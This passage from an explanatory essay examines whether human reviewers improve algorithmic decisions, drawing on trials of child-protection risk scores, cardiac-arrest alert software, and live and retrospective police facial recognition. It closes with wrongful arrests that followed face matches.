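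De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the screeners had heard the call, could open the original records and had learned the job before the score existed. The fault affected the score's inputs but not the records. Screeners may therefore have reached the right decision by giving a wrong score little weight, without noticing that it was wrong. Discounting the score would still protect children from a faulty program, but it is a different skill from recognising an error.

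The corrected score is only another prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right. The researchers therefore also checked how often investigations led the agency to provide services. In the 11-to-15 group, investigations led to services for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' choices, but the selective-labels problem remains because the figures could not include families who were never investigated.

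### A trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured harm by linking child-protection referrals to hospital records from across Colorado, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of the 4,681 referrals in the trial, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They chose to consult it in at least 73% of those decisions.

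Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, according to the February 2026 version. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that came largely from the worst-affected 1% of children. The total number of investigations did not rise, so the teams had made better choices about which families to investigate. Hospital records miss harm that never leads to treatment, but unlike investigation results, they are available whether or not a screener opens an investigation.

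The teams did not achieve this by following the score, as investigations did not increase for the children with high scores. The meeting notes suggest that the teams spent more time on facts the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The score came from child-welfare records that the workers could already open, so it may have saved them from piecing together a family's past and left more time for the new allegation. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams considered where a visit would help, a question that Imai and colleagues think a risk score does not answer.

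The evidence that the teams beat the score alone is weaker, because legal and practical obstacles kept the trial from including a group of cases decided only by the score. The researchers used two methods to estimate how such a group would have fared, and concluded that teams with the score would probably do better. They also found that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, apparently without any rise in harm. But only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, and the estimated reductions in health gaps between groups were not statistically significant.

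A later trial in Northampton County gives some support to the result. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months, and for some of them supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. The paper reports that the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. Supervisors do seem to have acted on high scores in this trial. Later reports are a less independent measure than hospital records, because a child in foster care has left the home that earlier reports were about.

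### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency calls largely avoid the selective-labels problem, because the dispatcher's decision doesn't change whether the patient's heart has stopped. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Between September 2018 and December 2019, when the software flagged a possible arrest, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. They used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to find out which patients had been in cardiac arrest.

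Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), and the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. Dispatchers took 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of arrests without the alert, so an improvement that large was impossible. A small benefit may therefore have gone undetected.

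The software had found all 654 of these cardiac arrests only because the comparison left out any that it missed. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, it caught 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether the software or the dispatcher is the better judge depends on whether catching those extra arrests justifies sending the extra ambulances.

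The dispatchers' reluctance is understandable, since more than four in five alerts were false and they had little to help them tell which were true. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not explain its predictions. It transcribed the call and classified the words, so it relied on the same conversation as the dispatcher. The dispatcher could also hear the caller's tone and choose the next question, but had no separate source of information about the patient.

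Speech software has improved greatly since the trial. In November 2025, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* still estimated that dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. It described clear potential for machine learning, citing a study of 108,607 recorded Copenhagen calls. Researchers can use recordings to test what software detects, but the trial had already shown that better detection does not necessarily change what dispatchers do.

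### Did extra information explain who gained?

If premise 2 is right, pairs should gain where the person knows something the machine doesn't.

| Setting | What the person had and the machine lacked | Result against the person alone | Result against the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County | A court hearing | No clear change | Fewer needless bail decisions |
| Bail, another US city | The case as presented in court | Not the question studied | Worse for 90% of judges when they overruled it, better for 10% |
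| Child protection, Allegheny County | The call and the correct records | More investigations led to services, in a before-and-after comparison | Screeners corrected for some wrong scores |
| Child protection, Colorado | The new allegation and the family's current situation | Fewer injury admissions | Better, by estimate |
| Emergency calls, Copenhagen | Tone of voice and the choice of questions | No clear change | More missed arrests, far fewer false alarms |

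The child-protection studies fit this prediction well. The Copenhagen results fit it too, since the dispatcher and the software drew on nearly the same evidence and the alert changed little. The bail studies fit it badly. Judges in the second city could learn things in court that the algorithm did not use, which made good overrides possible, but most of them still overruled it wrongly.

The Dane County trial may seem to contradict that result, possibly because the judge there was a good one. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a trial with a single judge cannot show what a typical judge would do. The two studies also used different algorithms and measured errors differently.

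The result also depends on what the machine contributes. The Dane County score condensed nine facts, most or all of which a judge could probably take in from a criminal record. The child-protection scores condensed histories that workers had only minutes to search. This difference would explain why a score helped the Colorado teams but did not measurably help the judge, even though the teams and the judge both had information that their machine lacked. On this account, a person working with a machine does better than the person alone only if the machine supplies something the person would otherwise miss.

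Five settings are too few to prove this. The Colorado workers also decided in teams, knew what went into the score and could ignore it without asking anyone. Any of these might have mattered more than the extra information they had. A trial could separate these explanations by giving some reviewers the extra information and withholding it from others who see the same alerts.

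## Rare threats and the arithmetic of alerts

The judges and social workers in these studies dealt with fairly common problems. A visible gun in a crowd is very rare, and that rarity affects both how likely an alert is to be correct and how well a person checks it. Premise 4, that a reviewer will catch the system's errors and add few of their own, could therefore hold in a child-protection office but fail in a control room.

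### A million people a day

Suppose a million people walk past a city's cameras each day, and one in ten million carries a visible gun. The detector finds 95% of the guns and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other people. Over 1,000 days, a billion people walk past and 100 of them carry a visible gun. The detector flags 95 of them, or one every ten or eleven days. It also flags about 10,000 people without a visible gun, or ten a day. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 95 in 10,095, or just under 1%.

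The general formula uses the base rate (p), the share of real threats that the detector finds (s) and the share of harmless cases that it flags (f):

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The alert is still informative, because it raises the chance of a gun from one in ten million to about one in 106. But the starting chance was so small that even after a 94,000-fold increase the alert is almost certainly wrong.

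These invented figures show how the results over the 1,000 days might change with the threshold.

| Threshold | Guns found | Guns missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Original | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 40 | 60 | 100 | 29% |

Even at the very high threshold, where the detector misses most of the guns, seven in ten alerts are false. A good human reviewer would do much better at the original threshold. If the reviewer confirmed every real gun and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, police would be sent out 195 times and find a gun 95 times. The case for a reviewer is strong in theory, but it depends on people being that accurate when about 105 of every 106 alerts are false.

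### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police forces that use live face recognition report far better results. London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025 and received 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) put the false-alarm rate at 0.0003% of faces. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives similar figures for a five-month trial in that state. The British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations by June 2026 and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

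| Operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alarms | False alarms per face | False alarms per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Both rates use the same count of false alarms, but one divides it by the number of faces scanned and the other by the number of alerts. The rate per alert is therefore higher by a factor equal to the number of faces scanned per alert, which was about 1,500 in London and 4,700 in Western Australia. A passer-by can use the rate per face to judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, and so does the person the officer is about to stop.

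Critics object to the rate per face because it makes almost any system look good. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia accused the Western Australian police of "severely gilding the lily" with their rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). He wanted an error rate based on how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. That would not measure the camera's accuracy, since a court can acquit someone the camera identified correctly. But he is right that a huge number of harmless scans can hide a high proportion of false alerts. Pacific Standard's *What Can We Learn From a Flawed Live Facial Recognition Experiment?* reported that a University of Essex study of the Metropolitan Police's early trials found the system wrong 81% of the time. False alarms fell from 87.5% of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025,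 according to the South West Londoner.

The rate per alert can mislead too, because it depends heavily on who walks past. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the railway trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned over 470,000 people and also produced one false alarm, but the pilot led to more than 170 arrests. The two systems wrongly flagged passers-by about equally often, but people on the watchlist walked through Croydon's shopping streets and apparently either didn't pass the station cameras or weren't picked out by them.

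The base rate also varies between deployments by the same force. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists seven correct alerts from 2,871 faces in Deptford on 27 July. Ten days later, near Leicester Square, a deployment with the same threshold and a watchlist of almost the same size produced one correct alert from 28,189 faces. A single false alarm would have meant that one in eight alerts was false in Deptford and one in two near Leicester Square.

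Neither rate shows who is wrongly flagged. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of passers-by were black. If the share was 40% and the errors were independent, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist could also explain the imbalance, so the figures do not prove that the software is biased, but they are not very reassuring either.

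### Why guns are harder than wanted faces

Baltimore County's public schools run Omnilert's gun detector on 9,500 cameras, and it has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. The state's inspector general for education, who investigated the Doritos false alarm at Kenwood High School, found that fewer than 1% of the alerts required staff to notify police, according to The Banner. This share is not quite the same as the detector's precision, because a correct alert for a theatre prop or a police officer's pistol would not require a call to the police.

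The base rate probably explains most of the gap in precision between face matching in London and gun detection in Baltimore. About one face in 1,500 in London produced a correct alert, partly because the police chose busy places with a lot of crime. Visible guns in schools are far rarer. If the detector in the invented city had the Metropolitan Police's false-alarm rate of about one in 315,000, its precision would rise only from 1% to 3%. More than 98% of the London face matcher's alerts would still be correct if it had the gun detector's worse rate of one in 100,000.

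A face matcher compares one face with particular photographs, and an officer can usually settle a doubtful match by asking for identification. A gun detector has to distinguish guns from everything else people carry, including phones and umbrellas, and a false alarm may bring an armed response. A low alert threshold is therefore much easier to defend for a watchlist of missing people than for guns in a school.

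### After a correct match

A correct match identifies someone but often doesn't establish whether an officer should stop them. The Metropolitan Police recorded 2,067 correct alerts and 962 arrests. Big Brother Watch (2025) concluded that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

That is partly by design, because the watchlists include people under court orders and sex offenders under supervision as well as people wanted by the courts. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham flagged a registered sex offender whose court order banned him from hiding his browsing history. The match only gave officers a reason to check. They found that he was using a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months. In Western Australia, an alert alone gave officers no grounds for an arrest. Police there also reported 146 engagements with registered sex offenders and ten people identified for welfare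 checks.

Many checks find nothing that needs action. In Croydon on 28 February 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded 23 alerts, none of them false, which led to seven arrests and 12 cases of "no action". In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) counted 925 people who were stopped in 2025 with no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology. She points out that the force does not have to give these people a record of the stop, which they might want to show an employer to explain why they were late.

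Some of the 925 may have been worth checking, such as a sex offender who turned out to be obeying a court order. The force's counts don't separate useful checks from pointless ones. An officer deciding whether to approach someone has to weigh why that person is on the list and how an interruption might harm them.

### When most answers are "no"

People find rare things less reliably than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like checking luggage.

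| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, the volunteers stopped looking sooner. Stopping early is sensible if the goal is to be right most of the time, since "no" is nearly always the correct answer, but it is a bad habit when the rare item is a gun.

Some of these misses were slips. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people often realised just after answering that they had seen the target. When they could correct their last answer, they fixed many of their mistakes. A reviewer who can undo an answer might therefore miss fewer targets than the 2005 figures suggest.

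But the effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

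In the invented city, just under 1% of alerts show a real gun, about the same as the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment. If the reviewer dismissed 30% of the real guns the detector flagged, the two together would miss about 33 of the 100 guns, compared with five for the detector alone. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the reviewer sees a box around the suspicious object and doesn't have to search for it. Still, a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred phones and umbrellas in a row may need unusually clear evidence before calling the next object a gun.

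In London's use of face recognition, by contrast, almost every alert is correct, so the rare event that a reviewer has to notice is a wrong match. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), Papesh and Goldinger found that people comparing two photographs missed a larger share of mismatches when only 10% of the pairs showed different people than when half did. Letting people look again or correct their answers did not remove the effect.

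The police figures fit this finding, although the numbers are very small. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers questioned the person in all nine false alarms there. In London, officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged. The human check before the stop therefore prevented none of the nine mistaken stops in Western Australia and at most four of ten in London. The conversations did resolve the errors, since no force in these figures arrested anyone over a false alarm. Officers may have approached people despite some doubt about the match because a short conversation could quickly settle it. Approaching someone to settle a doubt is much less attractive when the alert is for a gun.

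A better detector can make its remaining errors harder for a person to catch. A reviewer expects mistakes and looks for them when half of all alerts are false, but may go weeks without seeing one if only one alert in 200 is false.

### Less time for each alert

The number of alerts also determines how long a reviewer can spend on each. In an eight-hour shift, one reviewer can give 240 alerts two minutes each, but 2,400 alerts only 12 seconds each, the pace that former Gaggle reviewers described. Two minutes might be enough to replay the video or call the school, while 12 seconds is only enough to look at a picture. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts, so it can remove the chance to ask someone who knows the people or the place, which is where human review was most useful in the school cases.

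Alerts can cause problems even when volume is low. A total of, say, 5,000 alerts over two years would have averaged only about seven a day across all of Baltimore County's schools. Reviewers could have had plenty of time for each alert and still become used to dismissing them.

Reports of child sexual abuse material show what happens at a much larger scale. American online platforms have to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes reports on to police. Software finds much of the material, and the center received about 36 million reports in 2023. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that police were overwhelmed and struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe one person uploading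 one image, yet only one might lead officers to a child who is being abused now.

Both of these reports might be correct, so a more precise detector would not help officers choose between them. Officers need more information about each case. Platforms can also shift work to the police by skipping their own human check. If a report does not state that an employee has viewed the file, American investigators may need a warrant to open it. The reports are still very valuable because some of them lead to the rescue of children. But when officers spend time on reports that produce no useful leads, they have less time for those that might.

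### Misses that no one reviews

A reviewer can't assess a threat that never triggers an alert, however much time they have. Police statistics largely omit these misses. The Metropolitan Police's deployment table has columns for false alarms and arrests, but none for people on the watchlist who walked past undetected. To measure misses, someone has to send known faces past the cameras and count how many the software finds.

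The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured misses and false alarms using footage of 401 volunteers, whom police had filmed in London and Cardiff in 2022. For misses, researchers put the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 police custody images. For false alarms, they removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the footage again, so any match for a volunteer had to be wrong.

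| Threshold | Watchlist faces found | False-alarm rate, 180,000 images | Expected rate, 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none seen | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false alarms in the test but increased the miss rate from about 6% to 17%. The number of false alarms also depends on the size of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with every image on it. A list with a tenth as many images creates about a tenth as many chances of a false match, while the share of wanted people whom the software finds hardly changes. A force that adds thousands of marginal names to its list therefore makes a false alarm more likely for everyone who walks past.

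The low threshold also produced false alarms at different rates across groups. At a threshold of 50, with the full list, the false-alarm rate was 2.67% for black women and zero for white women. At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but there were only seven false alarms to compare.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force used these results. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against setting the threshold above 55 because the software would miss offenders who threaten the public. He thought lowering it to 51 was not necessarily worthwhile, since this would find another 1.7% of people on the watchlist but add 0.23 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. His figures appear to be for the watchlist of 180,000 images. With 18,000 images, the change would add about 23 false alarms per 100,000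 passers-by. If that crowd included 50 people on the watchlist, the police could expect to find less than one more of them.

A field test for the same force found far more misses. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reported that the system identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist at the threshold of 55. The laboratory's figure was 89%, but its volunteers walked on bright days and were told not to look down at their phones, which may explain part of the gap. If the lower figure is closer to normal use, the system fails to alert officers to about half of the wanted people who pass the cameras.

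When a gun detector misses a gun, people can die. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fatally shot a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another student and killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software on its cameras, but the software raised no alert for his gun. A spokesman for the school district said the gunman had been in the wrong position relative to the cameras. The system later raised an alarm when it detected the guns of police officers who had come to help.

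Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gun had not been visible to the cameras. That is a fair defence of the software, but the reviewer still had nothing to check. A detector's success rate for visible guns can also be much higher than its rate for all guns. The detector in the invented city finds 95% of visible guns. If nine in ten people with a gun kept it under a coat, the detector would find fewer than 10% of all the guns that passed its cameras, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise that figure.

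## Face recognition and reviewers who follow the machine

When an alert reaches a reviewer, premise 4 requires the reviewer's judgment to be at least partly independent of the machine's. Police searches of photograph databases are a hard test of this because the software picks out faces that look like the suspect, and a person then has to judge the same likeness.

### How a retrospective search works

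Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, police have a picture of the person they want, called the probe image, which may come from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. The software compares the face with millions of custody photographs, taken when police detained people, and lists the most similar ones in order. Police can cap the length of the list, set a similarity threshold for inclusion, or both.

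British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the current software, which comes from the German company Cognitec. The rules require two human checks. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the probe image, and if the operator confirms one, an investigating officer reviews the match. The officer must also look for evidence before acting, because a match counts as intelligence, not evidence.

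### Nineteen strangers

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. That sounds very accurate, but each search makes 19 million comparisons, so the expected number of wrong matches is

19,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 19

Some people may appear more than once among the 19 images. These are still the faces, out of 19 million, that look most like the suspect, so telling them apart from the suspect is much harder than telling apart two people picked at random.

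One in a million is a realistic rate for this software. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the software much as it tested live face recognition, by searching about 180,000 custody images for 401 volunteers, with and without the volunteers' own photographs in the database. If each comparison has the same small chance f of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in N comparisons is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Solving for f from the laboratory's results and multiplying it by 19 million gives the last column.

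| Threshold | Person found when in the database | Searches with a wrong match when the person was absent | Wrong images expected among 19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | close to 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 15 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 42 |

The threshold that gives a false-match rate of one in a million therefore lies between 0.70 and 0.75. The police have not published the threshold they use, but the Home Office says that at that setting the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In this test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

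The last column is only a rough guide. The laboratory used clear pictures and a database with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women, a balance the national database is unlikely to have. There is also direct evidence that 19 is too high for many searches. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article, police inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Almost every search would have returned a match if each had 19 expected lookalikes, but about a quarter returned none. Some of these searches probably used blurred probe images, which tend to score low against everyone.

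The danger is greatest when the offender has no custody photograph. In the laboratory's test without a threshold, the correct face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. When the person is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong, however good the software is. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and 400 of the offenders are in the database. Software that finds 99% of those 400 will list the right person in 396 searches, but in the 600 searches for offenders who are not in the database, every listed face will be wrong. An officer who reads "99%" as the chance that the top face is the offender confuses precision with the share of offenders in the database that the software finds.

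### Whose faces come up

The laboratory found that, at a threshold of 0.80, 5.5% of searches for black volunteers who were absent from the database returned a wrong match, compared with 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.1% for white women. It was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

These errors harm innocent people in the database, rather than the people in the probe images. Most of those harmed are from the same group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. If a force runs more searches for young Asian men, more innocent young Asian men will appear on its lists, even with unbiased software.

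A higher threshold nearly removes the differences in false matches, and the police briefly used one. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The complaint was reasonable, since some of the lost matches must have been real, but the lower threshold leaves operators with more wrong faces to reject.

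The Home Office argues that operators and investigators protect the public from the bias. They may, but the laboratory tested only the software and stated that whether operators correct the bias was outside its scope. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the planned replacement software, made by Idemia, reports accurate settings with no significant difference between groups. The replacement should make the lists fairer, although a search of 19 million faces will still return close lookalikes.

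### Why a witness may add nothing

Police sometimes show a witness the face the software suggested, usually among photographs of several other people. If the witness picks the same face, both matches may come from the single fact that the suspect looks like the offender, even though they seem to be two pieces of evidence.

Suppose detectives find a suspect through a tip about a stolen car, and there is an even chance that he is guilty. A witness would pick him from the photographs 60% of the time if he is guilty and 10% of the time if he is innocent. If the witness picks him, the odds of guilt are multiplied by six, and the probability rises from 50% to 86%.

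Now suppose that software chose the suspect from millions of faces because he resembles the offender. Even an innocent suspect will look familiar to the witness, who might pick him 50% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2, raising the probability of guilt from 50% to 55%. If the likeness is so close that the witness would pick an innocent man as often as a guilty one, a pick does not change the probability.

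A witness can still add details the camera did not record, such as the offender's height, voice or accent, but only if the police ask what the witness remembers before showing any photographs.

### Experiments on people who check the matches

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared an applicant's picture with the most similar faces in a large database and decided whether any showed the same person. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did 20 percentage points better than both groups.

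Experience alone apparently did not help the officers. One likely reason is that officers seldom find out when they have rejected a true match or accepted a false one, so they get little correction even over years of practice. The examiners' results are more encouraging, although they may reflect whom the agency selected as well as how it trained them.

People's judgment also shifts when they know the machine's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate whether two faces belonged to one person. Some saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels moved the ratings by about one step on the scale, so a volunteer who would otherwise have been unsure might lean towards "same".

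The volunteers distinguished matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, so they were still looking at the faces. But the labels changed how much likeness they required before calling two faces a match. This is a serious problem for someone reviewing a list of lookalikes, because nearly every face on it is similar enough to pass a slightly lower standard. Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, so an investigating officer's standard could shift in the same way when reviewing a colleague's confirmed match.

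In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) tested whether people using a facial recognition system could outperform the system alone. Their simulated system was right more than 90% of the time. In five experiments, people did better with its answers than without them but never as well as the system alone. They overruled many correct answers. They also accepted wrong answers, even on pairs of faces that people working unaided judged correctly about nine times in ten. Because participants made both kinds of mistake, simply telling them to trust the system less would not have solved the problem.

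*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) found that people and algorithms complemented each other. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of faces. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance of rating a random matching pair above a random non-matching one. The median AUC was 0.93 for facial examiners and 0.68 for students, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's raised the median to 1.0, a perfect score. One examiner and the algorithm also did better than two examiners together.

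The examiners in this study were specialists who had months to finish the task and gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's. They were not confirming a face that software had picked from millions. Phillips and colleagues therefore give good evidence that human and machine judgments of faces contain different information. Police lose some of the benefit of combining the two judgments when they show an operator the software's match first.

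### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have prevailed. Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily automation bias. Suppose an operator and a program disagree on 100 pairs of faces, and the program is right about 90 of them. If the operator cannot tell which ten the program got wrong, the sensible policy is to follow it every time and accept ten errors. But if records show that the suspect in one of those ten pairs was at work in another city at the time, following the program is automation bias.

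Whether a reviewer can reasonably trust the machine therefore depends on how often it is right in similar cases, and on what else the reviewer knows or could easily find out. A top-ranked face from a clear picture deserves some trust if the offender is probably in the database. It deserves much less if the picture is blurred or the offender may never have been arrested, and the reviewer can't tell either from how similar the two photographs look.

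Automation bias does not explain every bad arrest after a match. An officer may be short of time, eager to close a case, or poor at comparing faces. To separate these causes, a force would need to record what the officer thought before learning of the match, but the usual procedure leaves no chance to do so.

### What the inspectors found

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others knew this but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the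 results and took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also found people uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. That is a privacy problem, and it also affects accuracy because every extra image is another potential lookalike.

These findings show that the second human check and the search for other evidence sometimes fail, but not how often. "A small number of cases" could mean that careful forces rarely lapse, or that few cases left enough of a record to inspect. According to CaraComp's summary of the inspection, police do not always log their searches.

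### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a Thames Valley Police search had matched his custody photograph with security footage. He said he had never been to Milton Keynes and offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Police held him for nearly ten hours.

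The rules required a visual check by a trained operator, another by the investigating officer, and a search for further evidence. Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it rested on the officers' own visual assessment after the match. If so, the officers did check the match and made the same error as the software. Howard and colleagues' experiment suggests how this can happen without carelessness, since people who know of a match require less likeness to judge that two faces belong to the same person, but it can't show that this happened here.

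Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about 18, had lighter skin and a bigger nose, and had no beard. His solicitor adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the custody photograph dated from more than four years before the burglary. Police took it in 2021 after another wrongful arrest, when Choudhury was the victim of an attack. Gould is not a neutral source, but the photograph's age matters because Choudhury would have been about 21 at the time and may have looked more like the burglar then than he does now. The officers might have noticed the difference if they had looked for a recent picture of him.

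Location was the easier check. The distance alone did not clear Choudhury, since a burglar can travel 100 miles, but it was a good reason to ask about his movements before sending officers to handcuff him. According to Choudhury, the officers who interviewed him said they had known he wasn't the suspect after looking at the footage and his picture. They were comparing the same two faces as their colleagues, but may have had less reason to expect a match.

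### Trevis Williams

In New York, the police department's Facial Identification Section runs face recognition searches. According to a letter from the Legal Aid Society (2025), a detective sends the section a probe image, which it compares with arrest and parole photographs. Searching other photographs requires special approval. Department policy treats a possible match as a lead and requires further investigation before an arrest.

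Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and said the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

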